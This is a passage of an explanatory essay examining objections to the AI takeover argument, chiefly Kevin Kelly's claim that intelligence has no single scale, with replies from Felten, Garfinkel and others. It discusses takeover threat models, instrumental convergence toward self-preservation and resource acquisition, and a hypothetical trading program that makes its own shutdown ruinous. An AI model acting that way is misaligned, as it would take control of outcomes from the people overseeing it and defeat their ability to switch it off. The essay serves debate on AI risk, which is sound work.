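# Objections that intelligence has no single scale or is bounded by complexity limits

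## What the objections are aimed at

Since the 1950s some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control and do great harm, even causing human extinction. One group of critics disputes the idea of intelligence behind this warning, while many other replies concern dates or engineering. Some of these critics hold that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Others argue that mathematics or the complexity of the world limits what any mind can foresee or work out.

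Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known case against a single measure of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica, doubts that any mind could foresee and control the world. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn how they end is to run them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the main people who developed the warning, debated it with Wolfram in 2024.

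### The argument for danger

The warning comes in many versions, and most of them share a skeleton of four steps:

1. Machines can come to exceed human ability.
2. Such machines may design better successors, which design better ones in turn.
3. Greater ability brings power over what happens in the world.
4. The machines' goals may not be ours.

If all four hold, the future could come to depend on machines that pursue something people do not want.

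I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, worked out most of this early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), turned the prediction into a short deduction. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that it would be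 the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nonetheless supported the project, and opened the paper's abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

It follows from the definition that the machine is better than people at design, but not that the next machine, or the one after that, will be better by a wide margin, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

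Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014) and a shorter one in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In the talk, he used physics to support the first step. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibers at 100 meters a second at most, but can move at the speed of light in a computer. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These figures show that machines have a great deal of room to exceed brains in speed and size. They don't establish that more speed and size bring more ability, and some of the critics deny that they do.

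For the second step Bostrom used a formula, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, set out for an online reading group:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Suppose that effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance, *R*, stays the same, the formula becomes d*I*/d*t* = *kI*/*R*, with *k* a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, *I* cancels out and intelligence grows linearly. How fast intelligence grows therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody has measured. Grace examined each premise and did not think the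 argument for a fast transition held.

The third step rests largely on a comparison with other apes. Bostrom told his audience that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on people than on chimpanzees. He asked them to think of intelligence as a process that "steers the future into a particular set of configurations". Steering means acting so that outcomes fall within a chosen set, whether or not anyone can predict the path to them. The ape comparison is a single case, and it combines several possible causes. In the opening pages of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom credits human success to language, accumulated culture and growing populations as well as to changes in the brain, so it is not clear how much power a single mind would gain from intelligence alone.

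The fourth step has two parts, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, explains them well. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a mind as able as Einstein's that wants only to count blades of grass is logically possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still want some of the same things along the way, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The grass-counter would therefore have uses for what people own, even if it had no hostility towards them.

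The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The third and fourth steps would still apply if ordinary engineering made machines much more intelligent than people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, uses self-improvement to support the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility, but bases the case for a takeover on power and goals. An objection that defeats only the second step leaves the danger in place, though the danger would develop more slowly and might be easier to manage.

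### The line that Kelly attacks

Bostrom's talk also depicts intelligence as a line. Most people, he said, imagine the village idiot at one end and Einstein, or the physicist Ed Witten, at the other. His own line starts at zero and passes a mouse, a chimpanzee and the village idiot, with Witten just after the idiot and a long stretch beyond. He compares AI research to a train on this line that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville station. Brundage notes that Bostrom's book takes its comparison of the village idiot with Einstein from Yudkowsky, whose essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) shows mouse, chimp, idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end of a line that runs on to the right. The book also has a growth curve on which machine intelligence rises past the human level, then past the level of all humanity combined.

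Kelly objects that Bostrom draws intelligence as "a literal, single-dimension, linear graph of increasing amplitude", as if it were loudness. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, "linear" here refers to the ranking of minds, not the speed of progress. An exponential curve is linear in this sense because it still plots intelligence as a single quantity on the vertical axis.

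Bostrom did draw intelligence as a line, which requires a single scale, so the objection has a real target. His definition of superintelligence does not require one. It describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which compares minds one domain at a time without using an overall quantity. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an earlier paper of his, has much the same wording, with "practically every field". Good's definition also compares minds activity by activity.

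*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on an effective altruism forum, presses this point harder than Kelly does. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people do, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. The growth formula requires the measurable quantity. The claim that a superintelligence would be good at everything from hacking to persuasion requires the broad ability. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for skill at planning alone, since a mind with the full human range might well reflect on its goals and change them. On this reading, no single meaning supports the whole argument. This is a serious charge, though the argument could perhaps be repaired. A commenter replied that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once, and nothing in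 mathematics rules out feedback among many quantities.

### Scales, rankings and dominance

A single scale of intelligence would be one quantity by which any two minds could be ranked. Height is such a scale for people, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Many useful rankings leave some pairs unranked. For example, three invented minds might each be scored out of ten on three skills.

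| | Arithmetic | Finding the way | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Mind B | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mind C | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Which of two minds, A and B, counts as more intelligent can depend on how their scores are weighted. B wins 17 to 16 if the scores are simply added, but A wins 24 to 21 if arithmetic counts double, and no fact about the two minds determines how much arithmetic should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this argument about intelligence as a whole, which they take to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are vast in number and have no natural weights, so any formula that gives a mind a score of, say, 3.56 has an equally plausible rival that gives a very different one.

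Mind C beats A on every skill, and it beats B on two skills and ties with it on persuasion. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one, so C dominates both. It ranks first under any weighting that gives every skill some weight. The table therefore supports a partial order, in which C ranks above A and B, but A and B are not ranked against each other. Somebody who rejects the single scale can still say that C is more able than the other two.

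Dominance has its own weakness, since it depends on which skills are listed. If we add a fourth skill on which A scores 6 and C scores 5, C no longer dominates A. By this strict test, people do not dominate fish that sense electric fields in the water. Bostrom's "virtually all" loosens the test, but then one has to say which domains can be ignored. The strict version is also very hard to meet. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, another post from the group that read Bostrom's book, observes that the first machine to match people at every skill would in practice be far better than people at many of them. Long before that, one would expect machines to be far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

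### Where each objection strikes

The objections from complexity rest on three separate claims, about prediction, time and models. Wolfram claims that no mind can learn the outcome of certain processes before the processes reach it. The claim from computational hardness is that a problem may have an answer and a known method for finding it, yet still take longer to solve than anyone could wait. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that some systems, including the human mind, cannot be described mathematically well enough to build a machine from the description.

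Bostrom's book illustrates the problem of time with a search for proofs. In a system with five axioms, a program can find a five-line proof by trying all 3,125 combinations. A fifty-line proof has about 8.9 × 10^34 combinations, far too many for any supercomputer to try. Bostrom's answer is that a good program exploits the structure of a problem instead of trying everything. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was less sure that this would always work. In a 2015 interview that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. He offered this as a hypothesis and thought nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

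These claims apply to different steps of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith attack the first step, and if they are right, the rest hardly matters. Hardness bears on the second step, since a wall of the kind Bengio described would stop self-improvement at some point. It also bears on the third, since some problems would be too hard for even the cleverest machine. Wolfram's claim bears mainly on the third step, because a mind that cannot foresee what will happen may be unable to control it.

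The denial of a single scale counts against the first step only if "exceed" means "exceed on one overall measure". It has more force against the second step, because the growth formula needs a number. The economist Robin Hanson, whose long debate with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion was collected in a 2013 book, gave a version of this objection in 2014. He wrote that "intelligence" is only a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it, and that he could see no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the whole world. Kelly challenges the third step with a separate claim, one of five in his essay, that thinking without experiments achieves little.

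None of these objections applies to the fourth step, which concerns whether a very able machine would have decent goals. Whether intelligence has a single scale or is bounded by complexity limits does little to settle that question.

### Three conclusions that people run together

The critics, and sometimes their opponents, conflate three conclusions: that intelligence has no single scale, that machines will not surpass people, and that AI is not dangerous. In the survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), who is unsympathetic to the skeptics, separates the last two, listing "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" as different objections.

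The second conclusion does not follow from the first, as Mind C shows. A machine could beat people at every task anyone cares about even if no single number measures intelligence. To reach the second conclusion, Kelly must also assume that no single entity will outperform people at everything they do. That assumption is a prediction about machines, and evidence could overturn it.

The second conclusion also doesn't imply the third. In a comment on Grace's post, a reader described a stock-trading program with no general intelligence that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin a range of powerful institutions. The program never surpasses people across the board, yet stopping it would do too much damage. The scenario is invented, but it is coherent, which is enough to show that the third conclusion doesn't follow from the second. Someone can also accept the third conclusion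 and reject the second, by expecting machines to surpass people in everything but to be safe because they will have good goals.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel fully accept the first conclusion, and it makes them more watchful. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider. She warns that people who wait for AI to think like a human, as a sign that superintelligence is coming, may be caught off guard by a system that is very good at some things, very bad at others and never humanlike.

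## Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay and the first replies

Kelly, like Schneider, expects AI will never think like a human, but he takes comfort from this. His essay *The AI Cargo Cult* came out on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, an online technology magazine, and he used its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, as the title on his own site. Long Now, a foundation for long-term thinking that Kelly co-founded, described the essay as widely shared. The cargo cults in the original title arose on Pacific islands after the Second World War, when islanders prayed for the return of the aircraft that had brought them goods. Kelly thinks people who await a superhuman AI may look much like those islanders in a century.

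Kelly starts with the question audiences ask him most often, whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources and humans go extinct. He thinks this fear rests on five assumptions that nobody has evidence for. He counters them with five "heresies" that he considers better supported.

| | What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's heresy |
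|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | Engineers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| 3 | Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the copying of human thought in other materials |
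| 4 | Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The paired assumptions and heresies do not match up neatly. In the top row, the assumption is about speed and the heresy is about measurement. Their only connection is that a growth rate needs a quantity that grows. Kelly discusses exponential growth later in the essay, where he reports that he could find no evidence of it.

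### A disk instead of a ladder

Kelly's essay on The Technium begins its case against a single scale of intelligence with biology. He pictures evolution as a disk, using a diagram that David Hillis of the University of Texas made from DNA. The earliest forms of life are at the center, lineages branch outward over time, and every living species is on the rim, including humans, cockroaches, clams, ferns and bacteria. All of them have three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind them, so Kelly considers them equally evolved. The disk replaces the ladder of being that people imagined before Darwin, with the lower animals on the rungs beneath us, and the climb from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans that many still picture. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence either.

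That "likewise" doesn't follow. Hillis's disk shows that all living species have been evolving for the same length of time since their common ancestor, but it doesn't compare their abilities. Cheetahs and sloths are equally evolved, yet cheetahs are faster. If intelligence were a single quantity like running speed, the disk would look the same. The biology therefore refutes one bad reason for believing in a scale of minds, the idea that evolution climbs towards us, but doesn't settle whether such a scale exists.

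Kelly's comparison of animals is a better argument. He names eight, including a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a cat, asks the reader to rank them by intelligence, and notes that nobody has scientific evidence for any ranking. He considers two replies. The first is that the animals do not differ in intelligence, but zoologists have found remarkable differences in how they think. The second is that they all share the same general intelligence. Kelly says this could be so, but nobody has a measure of it, only many measures of many types of cognition. A blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, made the same point with three animals. Dogs read human faces, gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but they can't use tools as crows do. The blogger thought it pointless to ask which of the three is the most intelligent.

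Kelly's list of animals is good evidence that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but not that every pair is like this, because every animal on the list is clever at something. If the cat were replaced with one of the clams on the rim of the disk, few people would hesitate to put the clam last. A partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't, fits the animals at least as well as Kelly's conclusion does.

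In a postscript, the New Atlantis blogger conceded that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others and that IQ tests have predictive power. The blogger did not think this undermined Kelly's argument, but it does limit it, because the dimensions of intelligence do not vary independently within our own species. The blogger also predicted in the post that, if Kelly was right, AI research would produce really surprising intelligences only after it gave up on general intelligence. That forecast has held up poorly. The systems that have since surprised people most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, and they came largely from companies aiming at general intelligence.

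### AI as alien intelligence

Kelly thinks a human mind is a mixture of many abilities, including deduction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence, and short-term and long-term memory. He borrows the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's phrase "societies of minds" for this mixture. A squirrel's mind is also a mixture, with some abilities stronger than ours and others weaker. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. That number may be too high, but his argument requires only that squirrels beat people at one kind of memory. He places human minds in a corner of an enormous space of possible minds.

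Machines already occupy other parts of that space. Kelly calls a pocket calculator a genius in math and points out that a search engine can memorize every word on six billion web pages. He expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, much as inventors achieved "alien flying" by bolting propellers to a wide, fixed wing instead of flapping like birds. He suggests thinking of AIs as artificial aliens and sees their strangeness as their main value, because some hard problems in science and business may require human thought to work together with a kind of thought that people lack. He says we will want to call such a mind smarter when it solves a problem that had defeated us, "but really it is different than us".

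An AI could be both different from human minds and more capable. An airliner flies differently from any bird, and it also flies faster and carries more. It cannot land on a twig, so it is not better than a sparrow in every respect, but it still makes sense to say that it is faster.

Kelly makes such comparisons himself. He grants that combinations of AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction needs different support from a claim that such comparisons are meaningless.

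He supports this with an engineering maxim, that no design can be best at everything, and an analogy with industrial machines. As a class, these machines outdo any person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but after 200 years no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly concedes a lot with this analogy, because machines transformed physical work even though none of them could do every physical task well.

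Kelly also lists some two dozen possible minds, taken from his book *The Inevitable*, that are all superior to us in some way. Oddly, one is a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Kelly doesn't say why it is less likely than the others.

### Silicon and wet tissue

Kelly's list of heresies includes the modest claim that copying human thought in another medium will be expensive. In the body of the essay, he makes a much stronger version of this claim and challenges the Church–Turing thesis, a principle from the theory of computation. He dates the thesis to 1950, though Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published the work behind it in 1936. As Kelly puts it, all computation is equivalent if memory and time are infinite, and believers infer that a silicon computer could run a human mind.

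Kelly replies that no real computer has infinite memory or time, so two systems with very different hardware will not be equivalent in real time. He concludes that equivalent thinking must run on equivalent material, and that only something very like human tissue will produce a very human-like thought process. Growing such tissue would be expensive, and the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be just to make a human, which takes nine months. Kelly adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system of the gut, so a faithful copy would need more than a brain.

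Kelly is right that the theory of equivalence doesn't account for speed, and that one machine usually needs extra steps to imitate another. But faster hardware may make up for the extra steps. A modern laptop runs games written for a 1980s console at full speed, even though its chip has a quite different design. If the imitation takes *s* times as many steps, and the new hardware performs steps *f* times as fast, the imitation runs at least as fast as the original whenever *f* is at least *s*.

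Nobody knows either number for brains. Bostrom's figures imply that a transistor can switch roughly ten million times between two firings of a neuron, but that ratio is not *f*, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. The value of *s* depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry a copy would have to include. Kelly estimates neither number, so "slower in real time" is a guess.

Even if Kelly's claim about materials is true, it would mean that silicon minds will be unlike ours, a conclusion he draws and welcomes, but not that they will be less able. A chess program can beat the world champion without reproducing any of the champion's thoughts. The claim would rule out one route to superhuman AI, copying a brain in software, but leave the others open.

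Kelly himself now seems to hold the claim more loosely. In an April 2025 podcast interview, published as Every's *Transcript*, he recalled that the inventor Danny Hillis had built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and he suggested that an element of cognition such as deduction might be "agnostic to the actual platform". In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a 2026 post on The Technium, he explains that human writing holds some of the thinking that went into it, so a system that distills the patterns of the writing also picks up some patterns of the thinking. He says these systems, which run on dry silicon, imitate human intelligence only in part, but in 2017 he had expected complex minds in silicon to be "unhuman-like".

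### What Kelly concedes

Near the end of the 2017 essay, Kelly substantially qualifies the claim in its title. He says he could be wrong, because people might discover a universal metric for intelligence or find that intelligence is infinite in all directions. He therefore puts the probability of some kind of AI singularity above zero, though he thinks one is highly unlikely. He counts superhuman AI as a remote existential threat that deserves some thought. He also shares the broad aims of OpenAI and of people worried about superhuman AI. He agrees that engineers should make AIs friendly and work out how to give them values that match ours and carry over when the AIs copy themselves.

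Kelly allows that a superhuman AI has some small chance of existing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A statement has to mean something before it can be improbable, so he has accepted that the phrase describes a possible state of the world.

Kelly objects to letting a remote threat guide science and policy. He compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which would be catastrophic. He thinks the asteroid danger justifies supporting the B612 Foundation, which works on it, but should not determine what people do about climate change or city planning. The comparison is fair if the probabilities are similar, but the essay does not establish that they are. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike from craters and counts of objects near the Earth, but nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI. Kelly bases his claim that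 it is very unlikely on the five heresies, so the asteroid comparison is only as strong as those arguments.

### Felten's center fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist and the founding director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replied to Kelly soon afterwards in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the center's blog. He writes that the singularity is not imminent, but he thinks machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes.

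His main reply is that superintelligence could still exist even if all five assumptions were false and all five heresies were true. It need not be human, or like our own intelligence, or unlimited, because "it only needs to outperform us".

Felten does not go through the list item by item, but his point holds for each assumption. Exponential growth is unnecessary, because a machine could overtake people slowly. The cost of copying human thought does not matter if the machine thinks in some other way. A ceiling on intelligence matters only if it lies close to the human level, a possibility that Kelly raises as a question but does not argue for. Whether a superintelligence could solve most of our problems matters far more to people's hopes for it than to their fears. As for generality, the argument for danger requires broad ability but not a mind organized like ours. Kelly presents the five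 assumptions as the foundations of the takeover story, but the story does not need any of them as he words them.

Felten then splits the claim about dimensions in two. On whether intelligence has one dimension or many, he notes that psychologists have long argued about the human case, says he has no informed opinion, and warns against assuming that machines will resemble people in this respect. AI researchers had so far mostly built separate solutions to separate problems. He leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a collection of such solutions or whether somebody will find a single capability that outperforms people on nearly all cognitive tasks.

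Felten writes that it is "not correct" to conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Playing center field takes many skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is still vastly better at the job than Felten, because each is far better than he is at all of those skills. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension.

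Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. For quite a while, machines and people will each be better at some things, as had already been true for years when he wrote. He and Kelly largely agree about this period but disagree about whether it will end.

A commenter on the post raised the best objection, asking whether we understand intelligence as well as we understand the component skills of a center fielder, which we can measure objectively. The rules of baseball determine which skills count, and there are no such rules for minds. A second commenter built on this to argue that there will always be types of intelligence that machines lack, such as emotional motivation. That may be true, but anyone who argues this needs to explain why the missing ability would matter, since being able to whistle better than the center fielder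 doesn't make a fan a rival for his position.

The first commenter also complained that if machine intelligence works differently from ours, it is a different thing under the same name, and calling it superior changes the terms of the comparison. This objection is less persuasive because Felten compares performance, and we can tell whether a fielder catches a ball without knowing how he does it.

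### How often one mind dominates another

Felten compared a professional with an amateur, while Kelly compared a parrot with a dolphin. This difference explains much of their disagreement, and simple probability shows why.

Take two minds, X and Y, at random from the same population, and compare them on 10 skills that vary independently, with no ties. On each skill X has a one-half chance of leading. The chance that X leads on all 10 is

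(1/2)^10 = 1/1024,

or about 0.1%. Y has the same chance, so one of the two dominates the other in only 2 pairs out of 1,024. For nearly all pairs, the ranking depends on how the skills are weighted.

Now make X much stronger, so that it leads on any given skill with a probability of 97.7%. The chance that it leads on all 10 becomes

0.977^10 ≈ 0.79.

Dominance has gone from very rare to usual. A 97.7% chance of leading on a skill means that X's average score is about 2.8 standard deviations above Y's, if scores on each skill follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation for both minds. When X's average is *d* standard deviations higher, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 in the same units. X then leads with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Since Φ(2) is 0.977, *d* is 2√2.

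| X's average lead, in standard deviations | Chance that X leads on one skill | Chance that X leads on all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 6% |
| 2 | 92% | 44% |
| 2.8 | 97.7% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% |

Dominance is therefore rare between near equals and common across large gaps in ability. Two major league center fielders would probably be hard to rank against each other, but either would clearly rank above Felten.

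A defender of Kelly might answer that 10 skills are far too few. With 100 skills, the same lead of 2.8 standard deviations gives X only about a 10% chance of leading on all of them. But a lead of 4 brings the chance back to 79%, and a lead of just under 5 gives the same chance with 1,000 skills. Making the list a hundred times longer therefore less than doubles the lead X needs. So adding more dimensions is a weaker reply than it sounds, at least while X's lead is the same on the new skills as on the old ones.

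That condition has often failed for machines. If X has a 99.9% probability of leading on each of nine skills but only a 10% probability of leading on the tenth, its chance of dominance falls to about 10%, however large its leads on the other nine.

The chance of dominance also depends on the assumption that skills are independent. Suppose that X's lead on each skill is a random part specific to that skill minus a random part common to all 10, and that all 11 parts are independent draws from the same bell curve. Any two skills then have a correlation of 0.5. X leads on everything only if the common part is the smallest of the 11, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. Between equals, a moderate correlation therefore makes dominance more than 90 times as likely as it is with independent skills. If strength at one skill instead came at the expense of the others, dominance would be even less likely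 than 1 in 1,024. These calculations don't show which case describes machines.

### The impossibility of supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It appeared as an April Fools' joke on 1 April 2017, more than three weeks before Kelly's essay, so it was not a reply to him. The arguments it mocks were already circulating. Kelly names the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the paper's nine authors, among the smart people who take the takeover scenario seriously.

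The argument closest to Kelly's is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could mean having the same height as an average person, or the same volume, weight, or even the same value for the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, the argument goes, and people who talk about supersized machines have no particular one in mind. Any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, so the prediction is "not even wrong". In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues admit that some existing systems, such as lamp posts, exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

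The other proofs parody other claims about intelligence. In one, humans already have universal largeness because they can stand on chairs or climb on each other's shoulders. In another, no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. In a third, engineers can never build anything bigger than a human body because scientists do not fully understand how a body grows.

A parody of this kind tests an argument's logical form. Kelly argues roughly that there are many measures of intelligence and none of them is the correct one, so "more intelligent than humans" means nothing. If "size" replaces "intelligence", both premises remain true, but the conclusion that "larger than humans" means nothing is false, since a container ship is larger than a person. The form of the argument is therefore invalid, whether the subject is size or intelligence, and the fact that intelligence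 has many dimensions cannot by itself make the comparison meaningless.

The parody cannot show that intelligence behaves like size. It works because geometry links the measures of size. Doubling every length in an object doubles its height, quadruples its surface area and multiplies its volume by eight, so a big enough object exceeds a person on every measure at once. Geometry does not force memory, planning and persuasion to rise together in this way. A defender of Kelly can accept the whole parody and add the premise that gains in one mental ability require losses in another. The conclusion would then be that no machine will surpass people at everything, which is worth arguing about. Kelly does assert such a premise when he says that every design involves trade-offs, and his case depends on it far more than on the number of dimensions intelligence has.

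Garfinkel and colleagues also explain, in character, why they try to prove that supersized machines are impossible when "unlikely to be developed soon" would be much easier to defend. Many of the academics who worry, they say, already accept the weaker claim and still think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events, as people do when they wear seatbelts. Kelly's concessions bring him close to these academics. He and they could agree that the probability is low but above zero, and that somebody should work on friendly AI, and still disagree about how low it is and how much work it justifies.

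### What Kelly has written since

Kelly still thinks there are many kinds of mind, but he now uses the word "superhuman" much more freely. In November 2024 he wrote the memo that became The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), in which he repeated that intelligence is not a ladder. He wrote that people should speak of AIs in the plural, that none of them will think like a human, and that they can go beyond us in the way a whale's intelligence does. He accused "doomers" of believing the hype and assured readers that there was time, since the harms so far were almost nil and he saw no exponential rise in intelligence. When he reposted the memo nine months later, he thought it still held up.

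In the 2025 interview with Every, Kelly said it was "possible" that there is only one universal intelligence, of which engineers will simply make more, but he suspected this was wrong. He guesses that intelligence is a compound. For The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he asked ChatGPT to propose a table of the elements of intelligence, and it listed 49, grouped into families such as perception, reasoning and learning. He compares our present understanding to early theories of electricity, which even Isaac Newton got wrong, and expects everyone's ideas about intelligence, including his own, to prove profoundly mistaken. The chatbot's table illustrates his theory but is not evidence for it. He hopes AI will provide evidence in another way. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) compares AI to a microscope that researchers could use to take thinking apart and experiment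 on partial minds.

The biggest shift came in February 2026, when Kelly (2026), in *three modes of cognition*, divided human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He wrote that LLMs already greatly exceed humans at reasoning from knowledge, and that a single one can supply "a whole country of PhD experts". On the sense of the physical world, he wrote that Waymo's self-driving cars drive better than people, but most AIs lack the common sense of a five-year-old. He found continuous learning absent, and predicted that the next sudden jump in ability would probably come when someone worked out how to provide it.

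This argument differs from Kelly's 2017 one, which held that a mind good at everything was a mistaken idea. He now lists three ingredients of intelligence: reasoning, world sense and learning. Machines are far ahead on one of them and engineers are working on the other two, and he gives no reason why a single machine could not eventually have all three. By this list, a machine that exceeded people in all three would be smarter than they are, though Kelly does not predict this. He suspects that just making neural networks larger will bring diminishing returns, but he also says in the Technium post on LLMs that such systems have kept surprising the experts and will probably continue to do so.

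Kelly's use of the word "superhuman" has also changed. In 2017 he remarked that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, even though its memory is beyond ours, because people can do many things better. In The Technium's *Slop Style*, a post of November 2026, he describes AI agents that turn a scientific paper into a music video. To do this well, an agent must understand the science, compose the music, write the lyrics, choreograph and film. He says only a few humans could attempt all that, and calls it "a job for a superhuman". A single agent with all five kinds of expertise is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a "do everything" mind would do nothing very well.

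Kelly still doubts that one machine will dominate. Kelly (2026), in *New Units of Knowledge*, expects AIs to vary as professionals do, with one speeding through a task on which another stalls, and he holds that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. In *Swarm Intelligence*, an October 2026 post on The Technium, he imagines the world in 50 years as an ecosystem of "thousands of species of minds", some as dim as insects and others mathematical geniuses. He thinks this is more likely than one huge AI. He warns of sudden collapses, parasites, hostile agents, and harm that emerges from interactions among AIs, with nobody to hold responsible. No company or government would control the whole ecosystem, and people would have to manage it as they manage markets or cities, indirectly and with constant intervention.

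Kelly is still impatient with talk of the end of the world. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports a conversation in which Kelly said it "seems kind of silly" to expect either heaven on earth or extinction and nothing in between. Kelly also argued that people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language. If so, the lack of a visible break is weak evidence that no singularity is under way, which weakens his reassurances as much as it weakens the alarm.

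Others start from a similar picture but expect more upheaval. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. They compare this to great transitions in the history of life, such as the move from single cells to bodies, and call it the next "intelligence explosion". Kelly had offered a spreading variety of minds in 2017 as the alternative to such an explosion, whereas Bratton and colleagues see that variety as the way it would happen.

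## The claim that a mind good at everything must be mediocre at each thing

Kelly predicts that no single AI will outdo people at everything because, he argues, every design involves trade-offs. In the 2017 essay on The Technium, he accepts that engineers could build a "Swiss-army knife" mind that does many jobs passably, but he expects specialized minds to beat it at each one. He thinks people exempt minds from this rule only because they believe their own minds are general.

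In his fourth heresy, Kelly also argues that intelligence is finite, since temperature, speed, space and time all seem to be, and he asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". If people were close to the limit, and every gain in one ability meant a loss in another, a machine could surpass us at one thing only by being worse than us at something else.

### Hoel's no-free-lunch principle

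The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the trade-off claim in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay he published in July 2017 and later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He traces the dispute to two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is one variable, with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. In the "evolutionary" picture, which he prefers, each intelligence is suited to a small subset of all possible problems, as a species is suited to its habitat.

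Hoel grants that the deistic picture has a precise form. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's universal intelligence as its performance summed over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

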